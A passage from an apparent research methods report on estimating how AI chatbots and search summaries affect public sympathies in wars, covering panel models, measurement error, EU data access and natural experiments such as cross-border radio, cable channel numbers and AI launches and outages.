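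A more realistic effect would be invisible in such a poll. Suppose a chatbot shifts its users' sympathies by 0.12 SD, the size of the effect of X's algorithm on attitudes to the war in Ukraine, and 10% of adults use it. If sympathies follow a bell-shaped curve and the country is split near 50–50, the change in the share who favour one side is approximately:

Change in share = share of adults affected × 0.4 × shift in SD

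The 0.4 is the height of the bell curve at its centre, so a small shift of 0.12 SD moves about 4.8% of the affected people across the midpoint. For the whole country, the change is 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.12, or about half a percentage point.

A simple random poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) = 3.1 points

The margin for a change between two such polls is 4.4 points, because both contain random error. Real polls are often less precise. JNS, for example, gives a margin of six points for Gallup's 2026 survey. A pollster would need about 170,000 people in each of two polls to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point change. Even then, the pollster could not tell whether a chatbot had caused the change.

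The half-point figure leaves out people who never open a chatbot but read AI summaries above search results. If summaries moved the 60% of Americans who read them by 0.12 SD, the national share would change by 2.9 points. The half-point figure also leaves out spillover through conversation and journalism. If the other 90% of adults picked up a tenth of the chatbot users' shift this way, they would add 0.4 points and nearly double the original estimate.

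### Comparing people with their own past

In a panel survey, researchers question the same people several times, so they can check whether a person's sympathies change when their use of AI changes. This removes a major source of confounding, because upbringing, religion and family history, which may affect both chatbot use and views of a war, stay the same from one survey to the next.

The simplest method is a fixed-effects model:

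Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β × AIᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is person i's sympathy in survey t, AIᵢₜ is how much they used AI to follow the war, and β is the effect of that use. The term αᵢ is the person's usual position, λₜ is whatever moved everybody by the same amount at that time, and eᵢₜ is everything else.

Suppose people who start asking a chatbot about a war move from 50 to 56 on the sympathy scale over six months, while people whose habits don't change move from 47 to 51. The model compares only the changes, so the three-point gap at the start doesn't affect the estimate. Under the model's assumptions, events raised both groups by four points, and the chatbot accounts for the other two points of the first group's rise.

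That conclusion assumes strict exogeneity. People's AI use in every survey must be unrelated to all other causes of their sympathies in any survey, after accounting for their usual positions and shared events. *Causal inference for data centric engineering* (2022) stresses that no standard panel model can handle unmeasured causes that change over time. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) adds that fixed effects are less suitable when past outcomes affect current exposure. For example, someone who has begun to sympathise with the Palestinians may stop using a chatbot that seems to favour Israel.

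Spillover also violates the assumption. If new chatbot users persuade their friends, the friends' sympathies rise too, and the model counts part of the chatbot's effect as an effect of events. The method in *Causal Inference in Longitudinal Data under Unknown Interference* (2021) can't distinguish influence between people from hidden differences without further restrictions.

Fixed-effects estimates also leave out people whose habits never change. Someone who has asked a chatbot about Ukraine every day since 2023 contributes nothing to β, even if the chatbot has greatly shifted their sympathies.

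### When influence runs both ways

Psychologists often want to estimate how two variables affect each other, such as AI use and sympathy. The traditional tool is the cross-lagged panel model, which Wang and Hsu used. It predicts each variable from the earlier values of both.

*A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) uses simulations to show that, when people differ in stable ways, the model can indicate effects that don't exist. A committed supporter of Russia who always reads state media may happen to give a mild answer in March and return to their usual one in November. In the model's results, this return can look like an effect of what they read.

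*The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* applied the model to randomly selected pairs of correlated variables from a large longitudinal study and found an apparent effect nearly every time. Wang and Hsu's significant paths are therefore weak evidence of influence.

Hamaker and colleagues proposed adding a random intercept, a separate estimate of each person's usual level. The model first splits every answer into that level and a temporary departure from it:

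Sympathyᵢₜ = average at time t + usual sympathyᵢ + yᵢₜ

AI useᵢₜ = average at time t + usual useᵢ + xᵢₜ

It then looks for links between the departures:

yᵢₜ = a × yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + b × xᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + error

xᵢₜ = c × xᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + d × yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + error

The coefficient b shows whether people who were using AI more than usual at the time of one survey had moved from their usual sympathies by the next. The coefficient d shows whether people who sympathised with one side more than usual went on to use AI more or less than usual. The model needs at least three surveys, so Wang and Hsu couldn't have used it.

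It also assumes that the stable differences have the same influence throughout, that no unmeasured factor affects both departures, and that the gap between surveys matches how quickly the effect appears and fades. If a chatbot changes someone's mind within a day and the effect fades in a week, surveys six months apart will miss it. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, warn that such models usually can't identify immediate and delayed effects at the same time.

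Researchers still disagree about which model to use. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* rejects the traditional version, while *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* objects to always replacing it with the newer random-intercept version. Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2022) help explain the disagreement in *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects*. Some models require researchers to measure every important confounder, whereas the random-intercept model adjusts for unmeasured stable confounding by making assumptions about its form.

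If a person uses the same chatbot steadily for three years and it slowly changes their sympathies in a war, the random intercept can absorb much of that change into the estimate of their "usual" level. The model would then omit part of the cumulative effect that researchers want to measure. The traditional model includes that part, but mixes it with differences that existed before the person used a chatbot. Surveying people several times before they start using AI would help more than choosing between the two models.

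### Who gets news from chatbots

People who get news from chatbots are younger than those who don't, and they also differ in their politics and their interest in news. The Reuters Institute found that 19% of people who are extremely interested in news use chatbots for it each week, compared with 7% of those who are not very interested. Use is also higher among people who are very left-wing (16%) or very right-wing (15%).

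Fixed effects remove these differences only if their influence on sympathies stays constant. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to AI, people under 35 move six points towards the Palestinians in a year and everyone else moves two. If 40% of new chatbot users are under 35, compared with 25% of other people, the users will appear to move 0.6 points further even if the chatbot has no influence. This error is a fifth of the size of a 0.12 SD effect, which is 3 points on a scale with an SD of 25. Researchers can reduce it by allowing a separate trend for each age group, party and level of news interest.

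Trust is harder to deal with because it may lead people to use a chatbot and may also grow after a good experience with one. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. People who trust AI may also be easier to persuade, as Xu and colleagues found on several outcomes for health summaries. If so, a panel will estimate the effect on willing users, not the effect of a phone company giving everyone the same chatbot.

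The most serious confounder is probably the war itself. When fighting flares up, people ask chatbots more questions, but they also see footage, argue with relatives and hear politicians speak. The λₜ term removes the average effect of a flare-up, but people don't all react equally. If an Iranian American with family in Tehran asks a chatbot ten times as many questions as usual in the week of an airstrike, but changes their view of the war because of a phone call from a cousin, the model would attribute that change to the chatbot.

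More frequent surveys help show whether people's AI use or their opinions changed first, but they can't settle the question completely, because one airstrike can change both within hours. Researchers should also measure how closely people follow the war through other sources, so they can compare people whose attention rose equally but who turned to different sources.

A chatbot may also echo its users. If someone asks why Ukraine provoked Russia, the answer may accept part of the premise, and the person's chat history will look pro-Russian. A researcher who finds that pro-Russian answers correlate with pro-Russian sympathies may therefore have measured the user's influence on the chatbot. Audit scores avoid this problem because the auditor asks every chatbot the same questions. Researchers should calculate exposure both from the answers each person saw and from the audit. A correlation that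 appears only with the first measure would suggest echoing, though it could also mean that the audit missed the questions people actually ask.

### Errors in what people report

Surveys usually ask people how often they follow the news, and the answers are often inaccurate. In 2009, Markus Prior compared survey answers with Nielsen's television ratings and found that Americans overstated their viewing of network news by a factor of three on average. In 2021, Parry and colleagues combined studies of digital media use and found a correlation of only 0.38 between what people reported and what their devices recorded.

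Random errors like these hide real effects. Imagine that people who ask a chatbot 20 questions about a war move by two points and people who ask none don't move. If some heavy users report no questions and some non-users report 20, each reported group contains people from the other, and the difference between them shrinks. With purely random error, the estimated effect is:

Estimated effect = true effect × reliability

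Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences in use. It equals the square of the correlation between reported and actual use. A correlation of 0.38 gives a reliability of about 0.14, so a survey would recover only a seventh of the true effect per question asked and would need about seven times as many people to detect that effect.

Studies outside the laboratory had generally found that news exposure had little persuasive effect. In 1993, Larry Bartels blamed this partly on careless treatment of measurement error. When he corrected for errors in measuring both media use and earlier opinions in a panel from the 1980 presidential campaign, he found several strong effects, especially for network television news.

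His correction depended on assumptions about the errors. Errors that aren't random can also create a false effect. People who are passionate about a war may overstate how carefully they research it, which would make chatbot use look more closely related to strong sympathies than it is.

Random reporting errors distort results more when a study compares people with their own past. Suppose stable habits account for 80 units of the variation in reported AI use, changes over time for 20, and random reporting error for another 20. In a single survey, reliability is 100 ÷ 120, or 83%. A fixed-effects model discards the stable 80, leaving 20 units of real change and 20 of error, so reliability falls to 50%. Fixed-effects models remove confounding best, but they also need the most accurate measure of use.

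Self-reports are especially doubtful for AI summaries. People may not know whether the paragraph they read above the search results was AI-generated, and almost nobody in Agarwal and Sen's experiment noticed when the summaries disappeared.

### Recording use directly

Researchers have three main alternatives to asking people.

| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Browser tracking | Searches, AI summaries and visits to news sites | Most phone use, and private windows unless the user allows them |
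| Donated chat histories | Exact questions and answers, often from months before the study | Deleted chats, other accounts and everything outside the chatbot |
| Company records | All use of one service, on every device | Use of rival services, and usually the user's sympathies |

Of the three, only browser tracking can show much of a person's other reading, which researchers need to estimate what source the person would have used without the AI. With donated histories, a researcher who recruits people after a war begins can still recover what they asked in the war's first week, because ChatGPT lets users download their old conversations. A survey can't recover their sympathies from that week, however, so the early records are most useful for people who were already in a panel.

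People who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse. Someone who asked about a relative in Gaza or an escape route from Iran has good reason to refuse, but the war may matter most to that person. Researchers should ask both groups in the panel the same survey questions and check whether their sympathies change in similar ways.

AI companies have the most complete usage records and control who sees them. In 2025, Chatterji and colleagues, some of them OpenAI staff, published an analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Automated classifiers sorted the messages by topic so no researcher had to read them. A company could use the same approach to count questions about a war and score the chatbot's answers for slant. Linking those scores to survey answers would require the users' consent.

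### Access under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers some rights to such data. Article 40 covers very large online platforms and search engines, which are those the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must let qualifying researchers study publicly accessible data, and vetted researchers can also request data that isn't public. The Commission's detailed rules for those requests took effect on 29 October 2025, so 2026 is the first full year in which researchers could use them.

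A researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the company. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets.

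The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include harmful effects on civic discourse and public security. That would exclude a study of Americans' sympathies, but a study of whether AI summaries distort public understanding of a war could plausibly qualify.

Google Search and Bing are designated search engines, so researchers can seek data on their AI summaries under Article 40. The law covers chatbots only if the Commission designates them or if they are part of a designated service. ChatGPT's search feature is large enough to be designated, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to September 2025. Claude and other chatbots with smaller European audiences would not be covered, even if many people asked them about wars.

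Article 40 also doesn't override privacy law. EU data protection rules give extra protection to information about political opinions, religion and ethnic origin, and a user can reveal all three in a few questions about a war. A regulator might approve access to weekly totals for a country, such as how often Google showed a summary about Gaza, much more readily than access to individual conversations. Totals would improve estimates of exposure but wouldn't show whose sympathies changed, so researchers would still need volunteers to link exposure to changes in sympathy.

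### A panel for measuring AI and sympathies

A useful panel would survey people every month for a year and once more six months later. Researchers should complete at least three surveys before estimating any effect, so that they can separate people's usual positions from temporary changes. They should also keep a reserve of people who have agreed to take part but have not yet been asked about a war, whom they could survey within days if a new conflict begins.

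| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Sympathy | A 0–100 scale for each conflict, plus Gallup's question for comparison |
| Facts and policy | Separate questions on casualties, recent events and what the government should do |
| AI use | Browser records and donated chats, with survey questions for those who refuse |
| Other sources | News sites, television, social media and conversations with people from the region |
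| Political cues | Party, trust in its leaders and what respondents think those leaders want |
| A comparison conflict | Sympathy in another war that the person has never asked AI about |

Each week, researchers would combine these records with that week's audit scores to calculate the exposure figure introduced with the audits. Because earlier answers may still have an effect, they should also keep a running total:

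Total exposureᵢₜ = r × total exposureᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + this week's exposureᵢₜ

As in the model of steady exposure, r is the share that remains after each week. Nobody knows its value, so researchers should choose several values before seeing the data and publish results for each.

The number of people depends on how many start using AI to follow the war. For a simple comparison of changes between new users and everyone else, the panel needs a total of about:

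N = 7.84 × 2 × (1 − ρ) ÷ [d² × p × (1 − p)]

Here p is the share who start, d is the effect in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answers at the beginning and end. Wang and Hsu found a correlation of 0.61 over eight months, and the table uses 0.6.

| Effect to detect | 10% start using AI for the war | 30% start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 SD | 4,840 people | 2,070 people |
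| 0.05 SD | 27,880 people | 11,950 people |

The numbers in the table are for people who complete the study. If half drop out, as in Wang and Hsu's study, researchers have to recruit twice as many. If self-reports are as poor as those in the analysis by Parry and colleagues, the smallest panel in the table would need about 14,000 people to finish instead of 2,070. Surveying people several times before and after they take up AI, and averaging their answers, would reduce all of these figures because a single answer is very noisy.

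Recruiting people who already follow the war would raise the share who start asking AI about it. Researchers would then have to weight the results to represent the country. They should also set aside a group that answers only the first and last surveys, since monthly questions about the war may make people pay more attention to it.

Before believing an effect, researchers should check whether later exposure predicts earlier sympathies. Rohrer and Murayama describe this method, which comes from the sociologists Elwert and Pfeffer, as a way to detect hidden causes. A chatbot conversation in June can't change someone's sympathies in March. If June's exposure still predicts March's sympathies after all the adjustments, either something else is driving both or people's sympathies are influencing their later use of the chatbot, and either could distort the estimated effect. Researchers should also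 check for changes in views on the comparison conflict. If people who ask AI about Ukraine also change their views on a civil war they have never asked about, they may be changing for reasons unrelated to the answers.

Researchers would learn most by comparing people who ask about the same war equally often but use chatbots with different slants. A flare-up might make all of them more attentive, but it wouldn't by itself move each group towards the side its chatbot's answers favour. People might still choose a chatbot because its slant matches their views, so researchers should record which one each person used before the war began.

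## Natural experiments: broadcast signals, AI rollouts and outages

Even in a carefully followed panel, people choose their own chatbots. A natural experiment avoids this problem by using an accident of geography, timing or policy that changes some people's media but not others'. Broadcasting has produced many such accidents, because a hill can block a signal from one village but not the next. Two studies used them to measure how people respond to media from a hostile neighbouring country.

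### Serbian radio in Croatian villages

Croats and Serbs fought a war from 1991 to 1995, with about 20,000 casualties. Over the next decade, Serbian public radio continued to promote Serbian nationalism, and its signal reached parts of Croatia. Croats can easily understand the broadcasts, since the two spoken languages differ about as much as British and American English.

In *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2011), DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues compared 139 Croatian villages near the Serbian border. They tested reception with a portable radio in the centre of each village and found that 16 could receive at least one Serbian public station. The villages' population, location and wartime history didn't clearly predict which of them had reception.

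In the 2007 parliamentary election, radio reception raised the vote for extreme Croatian nationalist parties by 2.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 7%. Villages with reception were also 35 to 40 percentage points more likely to have anti-Serb graffiti. The radio therefore turned some Croats against the side broadcasting. The extreme parties seem to have gained mainly from the moderate nationalists. There is some evidence that the Social Democrats, the major party most neutral on Serbia, also gained, which would mean that the electorate became more polarized.

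To check whether good reception was simply more common in nationalist places, the researchers looked at Hungarian radio, which also crosses the border but which few Croats understand, and found no effect on the vote. But the main result depends on 16 villages, and the researchers measured reception two to three years after the election. When they adjusted for how strong the signal would have been without hills in the way, the effect of measured reception was no longer statistically significant, though a separate estimate based on calculated signal strength was significant. The pattern was similar in the 2011 election, but there was little sign of an effect in 2003, when engineers were still repairing transmitters and many people voted in refugee camps.

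A laboratory experiment in the 2012 version of *Cross-border Media and Nationalism* measured sympathy more directly than votes or graffiti do. Eighty Croatian students listened to 15 minutes of either Croatian radio or a mix that included Serbian news and songs, then rated several ethnic groups from 0 to 100. Those who heard Serbian public radio rated Serbs lower than those who heard only Croatian stations did, but their ratings of Bosnians and Hungarians didn't change. A more neutral Serbian station had a smaller effect.

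This complicates the use of audit scores, because the weekly exposure formula assumes that answers favouring one side move people towards it, and these broadcasts moved people away. But Croatian listeners knew they were hearing Serbian radio, whereas readers of an AI summary may not recognise its sources.

Many Croats tuned in to the broadcasts for Yugoslav-era singers and heard the politics in between. People similarly come across AI summaries while looking for something else.

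### The persuasion rate

A rise of 2.6 points in a village's vote doesn't show how strongly the radio affected its listeners, because many people in these villages never listened and some people elsewhere did. The persuasion rate corrects for this. It is the share of an audience who change their behaviour because of what they heard, among those who weren't already behaving that way:

Persuasion rate = (change in vote share × turnout) ÷ (difference in exposure × share not already convinced)

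The worked example in the 2012 version uses a slightly smaller effect on the vote, 2.26 points. Turnout was 56.2%, so the change amounted to about 1.27% of eligible voters. Exposure to Serbian radio was 31.3 points higher in villages with reception, and 94.3% of voters would not have voted for the extreme parties anyway:

(0.0226 × 0.562) ÷ (0.313 × 0.943) = 4.3%

About one in 23 listeners who could have changed their vote did so. An alternative calculation from signal strength gives 2.7%. Both rates are low compared with other estimates of media persuasion, even though the extreme vote rose by more than a third of its baseline. By contrast, Epstein and Robertson's "vote manipulation power" tends to look large when a party starts with few supporters.

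The least certain number is the difference in exposure, which comes from a street survey of 70 people in nine villages. The persuasion rate would be 6.7% if the true difference were 20 points and 3.0% if it were 45 points. Studies of AI rollouts will have the same problem if researchers know where a tool was available but not who used it.

### Russian television in Ukraine

*Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) studied a similar accident on the Russian–Ukrainian border. Some Ukrainian settlements could receive Russian analogue television clearly, while local terrain blocked the signal to their neighbours. The researchers compared how the two groups of settlements voted in the presidential and parliamentary elections of 2014, shortly after Russia annexed Crimea, and surveyed individual voters.

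Russian television increased support for pro-Russian candidates and parties on average, an effect described as substantial in the abstract published with the study's replication data. But while voters in places that had previously supported pro-Russian candidates moved further towards Russia, those who already disliked Russia either didn't move or moved away from it. The survey showed that the broadcasts changed attitudes and did not merely bring more pro-Russian voters to the polls.

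The average rose because the border region had historically supported pro-Russian candidates. For example, if television moves people who lean towards Russia four points further that way and everyone else two points the other way, the average moves 2.2 points towards Russia in a town where 70% lean that way, but 0.2 points away in a town where only 30% do. An AI intermediary that gave the same answers in two countries could likewise shift their average sympathies in opposite directions, so researchers can't assume that an effect found in one country applies to another.

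Both border studies have an advantage over most AI experiments because people listened under ordinary conditions, unpaid and free to hear the other side whenever they liked. But the listeners lived beside the conflict, and many Croats had been through the war themselves. People who follow a war from another continent may react less strongly in either direction.

### Channel numbers and years of exposure

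Cable television provides evidence on small differences in exposure that lasted for years. In the late 1990s, American cable companies often gave a new channel the next free number, so Fox News might be channel 25 in one town and 65 in another. People watch channels with low numbers more.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used Fox News's channel position in cable lineups to estimate its effect on presidential elections. A one-standard-deviation difference in position added about 2.5 minutes of Fox News viewing a week. Those minutes raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among people who watched more because of the position. The estimate for the liberal channel MSNBC was close to zero but imprecise.

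Martin and Yurukoglu found no sign that cable companies gave Fox News a lower channel number where they expected more conservative viewers. The channel numbers didn't predict how counties had voted in 1996, before Fox News had spread. They also didn't predict how much Fox News was watched by local satellite subscribers, who all had the same national lineup.

Two and a half minutes a week is a little over two hours a year, and channel numbers rarely changed from one year to the next. A person who reads a few AI answers about a war each week might spend about as long on them. Brief weekly exposure is therefore harder to dismiss as trivial, but Fox News had a consistent slant and an AI intermediary may not.

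Martin and Yurukoglu also modeled how people choose channels and how viewing changes their politics. In the model, removing Fox News from cable would have lowered the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. They attribute the increase to a larger audience and a more conservative slant, so it is not clear evidence of a cumulative effect. The model does include a reinforcing spiral, in which slanted viewing increases the taste for more of it, but because the spiral is built into the model, it is weaker evidence than directly observing people change their habits.

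### Comparing changes between places

An AI company usually launches a feature in some countries before others. Difference-in-differences compares how much opinion changed in countries with and without the feature. Comparing opinion only after the launch would be misleading, because the countries probably differed beforehand. The table shows the share of people who favour side A in two imaginary countries.

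| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Country that gets AI summaries | 48% | 53% |
| Country that doesn't | 44% | 46% |

Support rose by five points in the first country and two in the second, so the estimated effect is three points. Treating the seven-point gap after the launch as the effect would more than double the estimate, because four of those points existed before the launch.

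The method assumes that opinion in both countries would have moved in parallel without the launch. If the first country also took in many refugees from side A that year, their arrival might explain some of the three points. Researchers can check whether opinion moved in parallel in earlier years, but a war can affect two countries similarly for years and then affect one of them much more.

In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan applied this approach to real elections. Fox News entered the cable lineup in 20% of American towns between October 1996 and November 2000. Across 9,256 towns, Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where it had arrived. Martin and Yurukoglu later found that nearly 40% of the places in the comparison group actually had Fox News on cable. With corrected data, the range fell to 0.26 to 0.36 points. An AI company's list of launch countries could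 be just as poor a guide to what people saw, so researchers should check it against searches from each place.

The number of towns matters as much as the number of voters. A scandal or factory closure in one town barely changes an average across thousands of towns. With only two countries, an event in either can look like the effect of AI, and interviewing more people doesn't fix this. The estimate is also subject to sampling error. If each figure in the table came from a poll of 1,000 people, the three-point estimate would have a margin of error of about six points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, each of the four polls would have to include about 8,700 people.

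### France without AI Overviews

France was the only market in the Digital News Report without AI Overviews in March 2026, according to Google documentation cited by the Reuters Institute. Google may have launched them there since, so researchers would need to run test searches from France before comparing it with the other markets.

The absence of Google's AI summaries in France probably had more to do with French law and the demands of news publishers than with French opinion about any war, which makes it suitable for a natural experiment. The comparison also covers a longer period than most AI trials. Google brought the summaries to several of France's neighbours in spring 2025, so people there had about a year of exposure by March 2026.

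The difference in what people read was smaller than this suggests, because French users could still ask ChatGPT or another chatbot about a war. Google also restricts AI Overviews for breaking news, so on the day of an airstrike, a search in Germany might have looked much like one in France. Search results in the two countries differed mainly for background questions.

The persuasion rate can be used to estimate how large an effect to expect. Suppose the launch in a neighbouring country led 40% of people to read AI summaries about a war, and 60% of the population didn't already favour the side that the summaries favoured. If the summaries were as persuasive as Serbian radio, the share favouring that side would rise by 0.043 × 0.40 × 0.60, or about one percentage point. Detecting this would take roughly 78,000 people in each of four polls.

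France also has its own foreign policy and a presidential election due in April 2027. If candidates argue about aid to Ukraine, French opinion could move for reasons unrelated to Google. Comparing France with the average of many countries wouldn't solve this, because France would still be the only country without the summaries.

It might be better to compare people on either side of the border between France and French-speaking Belgium. They share a language and can watch many of the same programmes, so their other media differ less than those of the French and the Germans. Researchers would need to confirm that Google shows summaries for Belgian searches in French, and they would still have to account for the two countries' different politics.

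### Staggered launches

AI launches in many countries and languages at different dates offer more comparisons than France alone. If sympathies consistently move toward the slant of the local AI answers after each launch, or consistently away from it, a single national event is unlikely to be the explanation.

However, companies don't choose the order at random. They may start with large markets, widely spoken languages or countries with lighter regulation, and opinion in those places could already be changing differently than elsewhere. A company might also release a feature gradually, so few people would have it on the official date. For each launch, researchers would therefore need the weekly share of searches that produced a summary.

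Researchers can miss a cumulative effect if they compare a country that has just received an AI tool with one that already had it. Suppose AI summaries arrive in one country in January and in another in July, and in each they shift opinion by one point every three months. From July through September, opinion moves by one point in both countries. A researcher who compares the second country with the first will find no effect, even though AI is changing opinion in each. If the effect speeds up with time, the estimate could have the wrong sign. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each new launch only with places that don't have the tool yet, but fewer of those remain as the launches continue.

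### Bans, withdrawals and outages

Interruptions are easier to date than launches, but they are much shorter, and in the model of steady exposure a short interruption removes only part of the effect. The table assumes a long-run effect of 0.20 SD, with people keeping 90% of the effect from one week to the next. It also assumes that regular users stop completely and use nothing similar instead.

| Interruption | Length | Expected change among regular users | People needed per group |
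|---|---|---|---|
| An outage | 6 hours | 0.0008 SD | Over 20 million |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, 2026 | 19 days | 0.05 SD | 6,300 |
| Suspension of ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 4 weeks | 0.07 SD | 3,300 |

The real effects were almost certainly smaller. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023, after an order from the country's data protection authority, and restored it four weeks later. ChatGPT was only four months old, and few people can have relied on it for news. Its training data largely ended in September 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it could provide little information about the most prominent war in the news.

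Italians also found ways round the block. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose. Programmers are better than most people at getting round a block, but someone who wants to know about a war has the easier option of opening another search engine or chatbot.

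The American case is weaker still. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. These were presumably Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had announced three days before the order. Users had barely had time to form habits around them and could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor.

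Such a switch might still be informative if the replacement gave differently slanted answers. The relevant exposure would then be the difference between the two models' audit scores, not the loss of AI altogether. News of the withdrawal could also have affected users' trust in AI, and events in the wars continued during those 19 days.

Most outages are useful as natural experiments because they have nothing to do with politics. But a failure can affect users everywhere at once, which leaves no unaffected country for comparison. Time zones help a little, since an outage at midday in Berlin affects fewer people in New York, where it is early morning. Researchers should exclude outages that might have been caused by a rush of questions after a major event, because the event itself could change opinions.

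A chatbot outage can show where people go for news when they lose access, although no outage lasts long enough to measure a change in sympathies over months. If browser records show that users open newspapers during an outage of a few hours, newspapers are a reasonable counterfactual source for those users, but the comparison would be misleading if they scroll through social media or wait. Researchers could combine many outages to estimate how often users do each of these, and then ask a factual question to see whether people who were cut off knew less about that day's events. People may respond differently to a permanent loss, since they would have time to find a regular substitute.

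### People who ask in different languages

Researchers could compare people who use AI in different languages within one country. Chupilkin found that AI answers about Ukraine varied with the language of the question. The audit scored countries by their official languages, and Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia had the most pro-Ukrainian answers after Ukraine. Latvia and Estonia also have many Russian speakers, who would get answers less favourable to Ukraine if they asked in Russian. In each country, Russian speakers and speakers of the official language live under the same government and hear about the same national events.

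Latvian and Russian speakers don't use the same media, though. *Language and Political Attitudes in the Russian World* (2023) concludes that internet news, Russian social media and the messaging app Telegram were important in shaping Russian speakers' opinions after February 2022. These sources alone could explain a difference in sympathies between the two groups, and family history could contribute too.

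Comparing AI users with non-users in each group would remove some of this. Suppose the gap in sympathy for Ukraine between the two language groups narrows by four points among people who start asking chatbots about the war and by one point among people who don't. Changes in Russian-language media that affected users and non-users equally can't explain the three-point difference. That difference could still reflect who takes up chatbots, for instance if the Russian speakers who do were already losing trust in Telegram.

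A sudden change to a model would provide a stronger test. If an update made a chatbot's Russian answers ten points more favourable to Ukraine but left its Latvian answers unchanged, the media available to each group would be the same the day after as the day before. Any effect of AI should then appear among Russian speakers who use that chatbot but not among those who use another. Regular audits in both languages would show when such a change had happened. The test would measure the effect of the change in slant over the weeks or months that the new answers lasted.

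Researchers could also create the variation themselves by recruiting bilingual participants and randomly assigning the language in which they ask about the war. This would be a field experiment rather than a natural one, but it would separate the language of the answers from other differences between the groups. Participants might still react differently to the same content when they read it in their second language.

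As a further check, auditors could look for a second war on which the chatbot's answers don't vary by language. If the views of Russian and Latvian speakers who use AI also move further apart or closer together on that war, the cause is probably something other than the answers.

### Spillover and the loss of comparison groups

Accidental boundaries rarely separate exposed people from unexposed people completely. In the survey of Croatian villages, 38% of people in places where the researchers' receiver picked up no Serbian public station said they listened to Serbian radio at least sometimes. AI answers cross boundaries more easily than radio signals because people can share them. For example, a reader in Paris may see a Belgian friend's screenshot of an AI summary.

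If the launch moves opinion by three points where people have the tool and indirectly moves it by one point in the comparison country, difference-in-differences gives an estimate of two points instead of three. Detecting a two-point effect takes 2.25 times as many people as detecting a three-point effect. Researchers can look for spillover by comparing places that have strong links to the launch country, such as regions that share its newspapers, with places that have weak links. If opinion in the strongly linked places moved further in the same direction as in the launch country, the difference-in-differences estimate is probably too low.

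Once a tool is available everywhere, researchers cannot compare countries that have it with countries that don't. Martin and Yurukoglu used channel numbers partly because almost every cable company carried Fox News by the later elections, so availability no longer varied. A similar approach may work for AI, since some phones open one assistant by default and some another, and a search engine may place its summary at the top of the page for some users and behind a button for others. If chance or a business decision unrelated to politics determines who gets which, researchers can compare people who see more summaries with those who see fewer. This would measure the effect of somewhat more exposure to AI, but not the effect of having it at all.

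Most adults in the United States already see AI summaries, so researchers have largely lost the chance to compare users there with an unexposed population. Old polls still show what Americans thought before the summaries arrived, but they rarely recorded which sources each person used to follow a war. Researchers therefore need to collect baselines before the next launch. In countries and languages that don't yet have a feature, they could start now by asking people about their sympathies in current wars and their usual news sources, and by saving copies of ordinary search results.

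Researchers could prepare in the same way for wars that haven't started, by asking people about pairs of countries at serious risk of conflict. If fighting began, they would already know which side people favoured before anyone had asked an AI about it. This baseline wouldn't create a comparison group by itself, but without the baseline, a researcher who later found a natural experiment couldn't tell whether the groups already differed.
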